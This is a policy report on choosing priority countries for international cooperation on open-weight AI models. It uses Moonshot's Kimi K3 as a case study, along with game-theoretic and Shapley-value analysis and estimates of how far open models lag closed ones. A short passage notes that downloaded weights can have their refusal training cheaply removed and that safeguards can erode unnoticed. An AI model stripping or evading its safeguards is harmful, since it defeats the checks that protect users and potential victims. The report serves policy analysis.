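# Criteria for choosing priority countries in international cooperation on open-weight AI models

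## Open-weight models and what governments could agree about them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to input. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, alter it and pass it on without asking the developer. This makes such models difficult for any one government to deal with. When a company publishes weights in Beijing or Paris, people in Nairobi and São Paulo can download them the same day, and their governments have no say in the release.

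Governments could try to agree on how to handle these releases. They cannot negotiate with everyone at once, and many states would make little difference by joining, so whoever starts the talks needs criteria for choosing which countries to approach first. Those criteria depend on the agreement's purpose, on who makes, stores and runs the model, and on where in that process a rule could still have an effect.

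### What "open" means

Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, and the weights never leave the developer's servers. The developer of a fully open model publishes the weights together with the training data and code, so that others could in principle rebuild the model from scratch. Open-weight models lie between the two. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses the term for models whose weights anyone can download, modify and fine-tune (train further on new data). It avoids "open-source" because in software that term implies more openness than most AI developers provide. Many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or part of the code.

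The missing training data matters a great deal to a scientist studying how a model was made, but less to a government worried about misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and repurpose the model. The category of open-weight models is also very broad. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, held more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, and that some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times the size of others. Without a capability threshold, an agreement on open-weight models would mostly cover models that nobody is worried about.

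### Why publication is final

When the developer of a closed model discovers a fault, it can quickly change the model, block a customer or shut the service down. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control. The model is then an ordinary file that anyone can copy, every copy works as well as the original, and nobody knows how many there are. The developer or the hosting site can take the file down, but copies remain on private disks, and their owners can upload them elsewhere.

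Much the same goes for safeguards. Developers typically protect a model by filtering requests and answers on their servers and by training the model to refuse some requests. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters. The refusal training is still in the weights, but the new owner can change them, and Özcan and colleagues say this takes minimal cost and effort. They also point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often missed the change. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but someone has to enforce it. Meta's terms ruled out military use, yet its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

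### Marginal risk and the case for openness

None of this shows that a particular release is dangerous, because much of what a model could tell an attacker is also in textbooks, search results or the answers of closed models. Governments should consider marginal risk, which is the harm expected if the weights are released minus the harm expected if they aren't. People who disagree about openness often agree roughly on how much harm to expect with a release but disagree about how much to expect without it.

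Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 67.5 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, according to its documentation page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Two closed American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, score 70.0 and 73.0. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, another Chinese company that publishes weights, scores 46.2. K3 therefore gives an attacker no coding ability beyond what the closed models already offer, but much more than GLM-5.2 does.

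Comparing an open-weight model with equally capable closed ones, however, probably understates the risk its release adds, because closed services refuse some requests. Moonshot ran the same models on 80 of its own coding tasks, some of them about security. Fable 5 refused one task and diverted 13 to a fallback, and 10 tasks triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's guard against cyber misuse. Someone running K3 on their own machines faces only the filters they choose to install.

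Applying the test one release at a time can also miss a gradual rise in danger. Each new model may add little risk compared with the one before, so a regulator who only compares successive models could approve every release while the total danger climbs. Fixing the baseline at some past date avoids this, but then the regulator blames each new developer for abilities that others have already released openly. The evidence doesn't settle how much danger open-weight models pose. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of them. They did not take this as proof of safety, partly because nobody was tracking dangerous abilities before release, so the first sign of a crossed threshold might come from a model already in circulation.

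Open weights also have benefits. They let researchers examine a model from the inside, let a hospital or ministry keep sensitive data on its own machines, and free users from depending on one company's prices and goodwill. The most visible benefit is price. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) puts K3 at $15 per million output tokens (a token is a word or piece of one), against $50 for Fable and $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4. Estimates of the wider economic gain are much less reliable. Özcan and colleagues could find few studies of open-weight AI and had to rely on evidence from neighbouring fields, such as an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. Openness probably does bring economic gains, but that figure is little help in estimating what publishing one more frontier model is worth.

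### The release chain

An open-weight model passes through five stages on its way to users, and a different organisation may be in charge of each.

1. Training. The developer trains the model on specialised chips in data centres, together known as compute, which it may own or rent, at home or abroad. It may also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
2. Publication. The developer decides whether to release the weights, when, and under what licence. Until it does, the model is a closed one and the developer can still change its mind.
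3. Storage. A model hub, such as Hugging Face in the United States or ModelScope in China, keeps the files and lets users download them.
4. Running. Some users run the model themselves. Others pay an inference provider, a company that runs it on its own computers and sells access.
5. Adaptation. Users fine-tune or alter the weights to make derived models. They often upload these to a hub, and the derived model then travels the same way as its parent.

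### Kimi K3, from Beijing to everywhere

Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, announced K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at any one step. For the first eleven days it was in effect closed. People could pay to use it, but, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves. On 27 July Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a download of 1.56 terabytes according to Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, lists a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure alongside the weights, but no training data. K3 is therefore open-weight rather than fully open, although Lv's headline calls it open-source.

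Few people can run a file that large. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 of Nvidia's H20 chips, and that Moonshot itself ran short of capacity and put subscriptions on a waiting list. Other inference providers began offering the model within days, including Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips, which offers K3 as a hosted trial service.

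Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model. However, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months. This gives a Chinese developer some contractual control over large foreign companies that want to run its model.

Developers are likely to adapt the newer Kimi model as they have earlier ones. Fortune reports that the American coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent, Composer 2, and that Thinking Machines, another American developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

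The dispute over K3 concerns the first stage of the chain. On 22 July, before the weights were published, the White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke the same day of a trade blacklist and sanctions. Moonshot still published the weights on an American hub five days later. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration was meanwhile defending open-weight models in general.

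The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* quotes Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, who called the claims "entirely unfounded". Moonshot itself did not immediately respond, but one of its employees, Randy Xia, did in a post reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia argued that because Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and launch a frontier model in about fifteen days, which Xia sarcastically called a Guinness record. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce also cited the short interval and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Thinking Machines appears to have done this with Kimi K2.5, though Moonshot publishes its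 weights for reuse and Anthropic doesn't.

Xia gives a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable. The argument is weaker against the idea that Moonshot used Fable's outputs in a last stage of training, and it doesn't address the use of older American models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic had already accused Moonshot in February of abusing distillation. The public evidence does not prove the charge.

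The claim about chips has more reporting behind it, but it covers two kinds of conduct. Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, chips from Nvidia's advanced Blackwell line, and had used others in Thailand. Buying Blackwell chips would breach American export controls, which restrict sending specified goods or technology abroad, but renting time on chips in Thailand apparently broke no law then in force. Tom's Hardware also relays a report that Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwell chips in two Chinese firms' data centres in China, so it isn't clear how much the Thai chips contributed to K3.

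Washington has since acted to restrict the rental route. On 16 November it began requiring a licence for exports of advanced chips to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, according to ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). The same week, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, The Information reported in *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

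### Four possible aims

Cooperation could take hold at different stages of this chain. Four aims cover most of what governments might plausibly want from it.

(a) Governments could agree on common testing before release. They would decide which models need testing, which tests to use and what result should hold a release back, and they would accept one another's findings. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose a tiered system in which developers may open a model further as they demonstrate more safety. Because anyone can remove the safeguards after release, testers would need to examine the model both in its original state and with its refusals trained away. They would also need time before publication. Moonshot chose to leave eleven days between announcing K3 and publishing it, but another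 developer could do both in the same hour.

Governments could agree on common rules for hubs and inference providers. A hub could refuse to list a highly capable model that has no test record, or remove one when any participating government gives notice. Providers could screen requests and report serious misuse. Such rules don't affect people who already have the model file and can run it. They have more effect on very large models, because most people can use a model like K3 only through a provider, whereas a small model runs on a laptop.

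(c) Countries could manage compute jointly. Those that supply chips and those that host data centres would agree on who may buy or rent advanced chips, and would tell one another about very large training runs. One government imposed the November rule on five others. A joint rule would let Thailand or Indonesia help write the terms and perhaps give them a reason to enforce them. It would affect future models much more than existing ones, although a shortage of chips also limits who can run a large model at scale.

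(d) Shared access and jointly built public models. Governments would pool money, data and chips to train models that all of them can use, or guarantee one another's researchers and public services access to existing models. This would offer something to countries with no leading developer and few chips, which have little to gain from an agreement made only of restrictions. The idea has some support. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public, but the United States and the United Kingdom were not among them, and the signatories did not address what is different about the most advanced models. The partners would need some version of (a) for themselves once their joint model became capable enough to worry about, because they could not recall its weights after release, just as Moonshot cannot recall K3's.

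## What makes a country matter to an agreement

A country matters to an agreement to the extent that the agreement achieves more with it than without it. This difference is the country's marginal contribution. If v(S) is what a group of countries S achieves together, the marginal contribution of country i to that group is v(S with i) − v(S). To calculate it, analysts must first choose the aim that v measures, such as months of delay or the share of new models that go through testing. They must also specify the group, because a country can add a great deal to one set of partners and nothing to another.

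Size, AI spending and diplomatic rank are poor measures of how much a country matters to an agreement. *A minilateral solution for global climate change?* (Falkner, 2015) reviewed proposals for small clubs of countries that would negotiate on climate without waiting for everyone else. Most of the proposals were for a club of the countries that matter, yet the suggested membership ranged from two to about twenty. Part of the difficulty is that the list of countries that matter depends on the indicator used. Only five candidates rank among the ten largest by emissions, by GDP and by population: the United States, China, India, Russia and the European Union. Japan, Canada and Brazil appear on two of those lists, and nine more countries, from Saudi Arabia to Bangladesh, appear on only one.

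Emissions are a natural indicator of how much a country matters to a climate agreement, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Naím's *Minilateralism* could therefore select the twenty largest polluters, which together emit about 75% of the world's greenhouse gases. Open-weight releases can't be added up this way. A country could spend more on AI than any other and contribute nothing to a limit on releases, if its companies never publish weights, yet it might be the most useful partner for developing tests.

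### Substitution and what would have happened anyway

A country's contribution is reduced mainly by substitution, when a model, hosting site or supply of compute from outside the agreement replaces the country's own. Climate policy has a mild version of this problem, because when some countries cut their emissions, their industries' costs rise and part of the polluting production moves elsewhere. With open weights, substitution can be complete, because one equally good model from outside can be copied for every user in the world at almost no cost. Substitution can also happen inside a participating country. Moonshot and Z.ai are both Chinese, so a promise from the Chinese government that restrained only Moonshot would leave Z.ai free to publish the next model.

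A country also contributes little by promising what it would have done anyway. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when rivals hold back out of self-interest. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, so one firm's racing endangers the other however careful the other is. The paper focuses on equilibria in which each firm responds only to the current state of the race. When the risk is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader holds back. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

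Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to firms. If so, a treaty probably adds most where restraint is possible but nobody can count on it. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while. Their model is about developing AI rather than publishing it, so it is only a rough guide to releases.

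### Power, exposure and willingness

People give three different kinds of reason for inviting a country, and they are easy to run together.

One criterion is a country's power over the outcome, which marginal contribution measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on this criterion almost entirely. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council because no AI agreement works without them, and other states might join later if they have significant power or specific leverage over AI development.

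A country can also matter because the outcome affects it, even if it has no AI developers. For example, criminals could use a model developed elsewhere to attack its hospitals. But being exposed to such harm doesn't in itself enable a country to stop a model's release.

The last criterion is how likely a country is to agree. Falkner describes proposals for "coalitions of the willing", which leave out powerful laggards and try to draw them in later by offering benefits to members. A country's expected contribution is its power multiplied by its likelihood of agreeing. A country that would add 20 months of delay but has a one-in-ten chance of signing adds 2 months in expectation, less than a country that would certainly sign and would add 3. A country that would add no delay has no value by this measure, even if it is willing to sign.

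### Weakest links, best shots and thresholds

Which countries have power depends on how individual efforts combine. Economists have studied this for public goods, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay. They usually assumed that contributions add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) identifies two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone contributes, as when several landowners each maintain a stretch of the same sea wall. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest amount that anyone contributes.

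Scott Barrett applied these ideas to relations between states, first in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and then in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). The book arranges global public goods along a spectrum, from those that a single country can supply, such as a system for deflecting asteroids, through those that need most countries, to those that need every country, such as the eradication of polio (Anomaly 2009, *Book Review*).

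A limit on releases is a weakest-link good. An open-weight capability becomes available worldwide as soon as anyone publishes it, so one capable non-participant can defeat the limit for everybody. Barrett's closest parallel is the release of a pathogen, which leaves all countries vulnerable wherever it happens.

Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply weakest-link goods much less than ordinary public goods, presumably because anyone who contributes less also reduces their own share. They undersupply best-shot goods more. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed both predictions in laboratory experiments. Barrett's account of smallpox shows the same incentive between states. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to eliminate it too, because it could then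 stop vaccinating.

This comfort probably does not extend to AI releases. If every other country refrains from releasing a type of model openly, the last holdout can offer the only one available. Its companies gain the users and prestige, while every country bears the harm. The temptation to defect therefore grows as more countries join the agreement.

Developing a test for dangerous capabilities is a best-shot good, because one good laboratory can supply it to everyone. American researchers, for example, developed the polio vaccines with American charitable money, and people now use them around the world. The country to approach is the one with the best laboratory, and its marginal contribution is how much better its test is than the next best. But a lone supplier may work on its own problems. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of global health research funds went to the diseases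 that make up 90% of the burden on the world's poorest people. A test built in one country could similarly neglect other countries' languages and infrastructure.

A threshold good appears only once contributions reach a certain level, and the country whose contribution brings the total to that level can look more important than it is. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the treaty could not enter into force without Russia. Russia's ratification brought it into force but contributed much less to its purpose, because without the United States the treaty could do little about the concentration of greenhouse gases.

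The four aims that governments might pursue combine these cases:

- Testing before release needs the best laboratory to write the tests and every capable publisher to act on the results.
- Rules for hubs and inference providers resemble a weakest link, but a less strict one. A hub outside the agreement weakens the rules without cancelling them, since some users won't bother to look for it. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) uses the term "weaker link" for such intermediate cases and treats Hirshleifer's as the extremes.
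- Joint management of compute has a threshold. It achieves little while a developer can still rent enough chips for a large training run outside the agreement, and much more once no such place is left.
- A jointly built public model has a threshold of cost. If one country's benefit exceeds the whole cost, that country may well build the model alone. If no country's benefit does, but the benefits of all of them together do, they have to coordinate, as European states did to build the CERN particle physics laboratory.

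### Three countries and 21 months

An invented example shows how the weakest-link case works when countries differ in ability. Suppose a new capability appears in the best closed models at month 0. Country A can publish an open-weight model with that capability at month 3, B at month 6 and C at month 12. If none of the three publishes one, the capability becomes openly available at month 24 by some other route. Each country publishes as soon as it can unless it joins the agreement. The delay gained is the time from month 3 to the first release by a non-participant.

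An agreement with A alone gains 3 months, because B publishes at month 6. An agreement with A and B gains 9 months, and one with all three gains 21. One with B and C but not A gains nothing, because A still publishes at month 3. One with A and C gains 3 months, the same as with A alone.

Each country's contribution therefore depends on which countries joined before it. The table shows how many months each one adds under the six possible joining orders.

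| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 18 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 18 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 7 | 4 |

These averages are called Shapley values, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) describes the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random, with all orders equally likely. The general formula, given in MathWorld's *Shapley Value*, weights each marginal contribution v(S with i) − v(S) by |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, where S is the set of players who joined before i, |S| is the size of that set and n is the total number of players. With three countries, the weight is 1/3 for joining first, 1/3 for joining last and 1/6 for joining after one particular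 partner. A's value is therefore 3/3 + 9/6 + 3/6 + 21/3 = 10.

A quicker way to get these numbers is to divide each period of delay equally among the countries whose restraint it needs. The first 3 months need only A's restraint, so A gets credit for all 3. The next 6 need A and B, who get 3 each. The last 12 need all three countries, who get 4 each.

B is the country a negotiator is most likely to underrate, because it is behind A and its restraint adds no delay while A publishes. But B's release date limits the delay A can achieve alone. B adds 6 months when it joins A, twice what A gained by itself, and if B drops out of the full agreement, the delay falls from 21 months to 3. The size of the gap between A and B matters more than their ranking. If B could publish at month 4 instead of month 6, the averages would be 9, 8 and 4, making A and B almost equally important.

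C adds nothing in four of the six orders in which the countries could join. In the other two, where A and B have already joined, it adds 12 months, more than A and B achieve together. A government that needs only 9 months to prepare can leave C for later, but one that needs 18 months can't.

The averages are better as a rough index of each country's importance than as a timetable. Negotiators choose whom to approach, so the six orders aren't equally likely. Shapley's definition also assumes that players can transfer their gains freely, as they can with money, but A cannot transfer a few months of delay to C.

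### When the follower depends on the leader

In the example so far, each country progresses independently of the others. But B's developers might fine-tune A's published weights or train on the outputs of A's model, much as Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate training data. A's restraint would then slow B too.

Suppose B reaches the capability at month 6 only because A published at month 3, and that without A's model B would need until month 10. An agreement with A alone now gains 7 months instead of 3. The full agreement still gains 21, but the averages shift to 12 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. If B would need until month 15 without A's model, the averages become 13.5 for A, 3 for B and 4.5 for C, so B matters less than C. If neither B nor C could reach the capability before month 24 without A's weights, A alone accounts for all 21 months and there is no need to negotiate with anyone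 else.

A country with an impressive model may be a low priority if its developers mostly build on someone else's releases. If they learn from a closed model through a paid service, though, another country's decision not to publish weights does nothing to slow them, and the country to talk to is the one that hosts the service.

The countries that matter to an agreement can also change quickly. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a limit on training compute signed by the NATO states and China, with weaker countries outside. Finke's most representative example of a reason to withdraw is a non-signatory, previously far behind, that buys enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal because the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build. On those figures,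 a country that contributes nothing today could decide the agreement's outcome within a year, so any list of priority countries needs revising at least once a year.

### Whom the delay holds back

In the example, every month of delay counts as a gain. But withholding a model also delays the people who would use it for defence, such as those who find and patch software flaws. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this trade-off.

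Commey's model has three groups. When a developer withholds an AI model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may seek a substitute by stealing the weights, distilling a hosted service or using a comparable foreign release. Defenders can also look for substitutes, but often with fewer means. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is publicly available. Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find adequate substitutes at random and independently of each other, each at a constant yearly rate (λS for adversaries and λD for defenders). In the baseline, λS is 0.95 and λD is 0.70, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43.

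Restriction therefore gives adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. The extra capability that release gives a group at time t is q·e^(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to the group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute. At the baseline rates, that chance after one year is about 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders, so release helps defenders more if the model is equally useful to both. With λS at 0.2 and λD at 1.5, the result reverses, and release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so release gives them nearly the full benefit in either case.

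Commey then compares four policies by total welfare, the discounted benefit of access minus the harm from misuse and a one-time penalty for releases that nobody can withdraw. A higher (less negative) total is better.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of 2,048 parameter settings in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for selected defenders, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
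| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The best early-access period at the baseline is 1.72 years, but this isn't a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allows. The shares aren't probabilities, because they depend heavily on which parameter values Commey tries, and none of the parameters comes from data. The share for controlled access rises from 7.7% with narrow ranges to 32.3% with wide ones. The patterns are more informative than the percentages. Controlled access wins more often when opportunistic misuse is severe, and less often when adversaries find substitutes quickly.

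The model does not include coalitions of countries, but foreign releases contribute to both λS and λD, and an agreement would close that route for both groups. Suppose that foreign releases add 0.5 per year to each rate. Without them, adversaries would wait 2.2 years on average and defenders 5. Both groups would wait longer, but the gap would grow from about four and a half months to almost three years, because adversaries could still steal and distil models. A successful release limit could therefore leave defenders further behind adversaries unless it also gave defenders early access.

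Early access helps only if defenders deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute. At the baseline speeds, the chance of this is about 72% over the 1.72-year period. Commey shows that it can be as low as 11% over a full year when defenders are slow and adversaries are fast.

### Countries that bear the harm

A fourth country, D, will never train a frontier model, but its hospitals and power companies are easy targets. D adds nothing to the agreement regardless of the order in which countries join, so its Shapley value is zero no matter how much harm it suffers. Choosing countries by marginal contribution therefore leaves D out, which looks unjust.

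Eckersley (2012), in *Moving Forward in the Climate Negotiations*, criticises climate clubs that admit only the major emitters as elitist, procedurally unjust and likely to be self-serving. The last criticism is the most practical, since powerful countries tend to negotiate about their own problems. IIED's *The power of the process* gives examples of what they might leave out. The UN climate talks produced a fund for loss and damage in the most vulnerable countries, and the group of least developed countries proposed tripling the money for adaptation.

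Naím replies that talks among nearly 200 countries have stopped producing results, and that a small group can make a deal first and let others join on the same terms. The 2009 Copenhagen climate talks give this some support. Falkner notes that two weeks of full negotiations there failed to deliver a treaty, and that progress came only when a few leaders met separately at the end. Eckersley also doubts that talks among all countries will produce a timely treaty, and proposes a small council with seats for the most capable, most responsible and most vulnerable countries.

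Naím's answer deals with delay better than with self-service. A country that joins later can accept or refuse the rules, but by then others have decided which capabilities to hold back and which harms to test for. The objection combines the question of whose restraint to seek first with the question of who should have a say in what that restraint is for. It seems better to separate them. Marginal contribution is a good guide to the first question but a poor guide to the second, where exposed countries have a strong claim. Seats for a few exposed countries would slow the talks somewhat, though much less than inviting everyone. D's signature would not extend the 21 months, but its presence in the talks could affect whether its hospitals get early access and patch their systems before month 24.

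## Capacity to build and release advanced open models

The three-country example used invented release dates. Real release dates depend on whether a country's developers can train a near-frontier model from scratch, and whether they publish such models or might start to. A country scores on this criterion only if both are true. How close to the frontier a model must be depends on how much time governments want to prepare for a new capability.

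The definition requires training from scratch because a developer that only adapts foreign weights can't replace a model if its maker withholds it. A developer that builds on its own earlier model still qualifies. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October 2026, is a further-trained version of K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), but this doesn't reduce China's capacity.

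### Measuring the lag

Frontier lag is the time between when a capability first appears in the best closed models and when it appears in an open-weight model. Analysts estimate it by scoring both kinds of model on the same tests and finding how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's current score.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the closed models. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

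The 93-day lag includes 29 days after Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, because an open model's lag grows every day until a better one replaces it. The lag was 52 days when Moonshot first offered the model as a paid service, and 64 days when it published the weights twelve days later. The lag at publication is the right measure for this example because that is when the capability becomes available to everyone. By that measure, K3 was 95 days behind in July, and DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, was 130 days behind.

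The research group Epoch AI averages over time instead. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model on its own index of many benchmarks and measured how long ago the best closed model was not significantly better. This gap averaged four months. Epoch uses a generous rule, counting an open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the average grows to six months. The rule matters so much because the margins of error for different models can overlap widely. They do for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April and which scored 151.6, and for the two closed models on either side of it, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5).

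Open models' lag behind closed ones also differs by subject, and the lag in hacking ability has had the most attention. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimates that lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In simulated network attacks, including a 32-step corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

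In October 2026, Epoch estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. The top open-weight model by then, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch's estimate is longer than the British one because Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, counts back from October rather than from GLM-5.3's release in August. Counted from the release, the lag was four or five months, well inside the British range.

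In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open model matched the closed one, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks. The lag has stayed about the same while both open and closed models have become much better at hacking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), but that estimate now looks too long.

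### One model, four lags

The estimates diverge most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026. It was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different Artificial Analysis index than Raschka does, estimates a gap of 2.2 months. The gap was five months on AISI's short hacking tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a gap of about eight months.

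CAISI compared models using a method from school testing. In this method, a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as that difference grows. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the resulting scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task.

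The gap varied greatly between subjects. DeepSeek V4 solved 97% of one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, it scored 44% against 78%. Open models generally lag further on private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. Epoch suggests that open developers tune their models more heavily to the public tests.

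CAISI is part of a government with an interest in showing that China is behind, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek picked which results to report. The most useful estimate for an agreement would come from private tests of the particular capability that worries governments. None of these estimates can include models that closed developers have trained but not released, and those models would make the true lag longer.

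| Estimate | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 93 days (64 at publication) | 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General index | 177 days (175 at publication) | 3 December |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 months | October |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months | Its release in June |
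| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best on each day | General index | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) | Average, January–May |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, some private tests | About 8 months | April |

### China, the United States and France

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 key open-weight releases since 2023, of which 11 are Chinese, five American and two French. Of the 11 models released since December 2024, all are Chinese except OpenAI's gpt-oss.

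China's position in open-weight AI doesn't depend on any one company. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the three leading open-weight models at the end of April 2026 came from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, and all three had come out in the previous week. Moonshot and Xiaomi tied at 54 points and DeepSeek scored 52, so the top score would have been the same without Moonshot's model. By October, Z.ai led on hacking. A promise from the Chinese government would have to cover all of these developers.

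Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with rival models when it published Ergo's weights on 1 December. The table shows the percentage of tasks that six open-weight models and two closed models solved on three software tests. Amazon drew the last test from its own businesses and did not use it in training.

| Model | Country | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Amazon's private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 77.9 | 63.3 | 58.6 |
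| Ergo | United States | 74.2 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 69.5 | 36.9 | 44.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | 67.3 | 12.9 | 51.3 |
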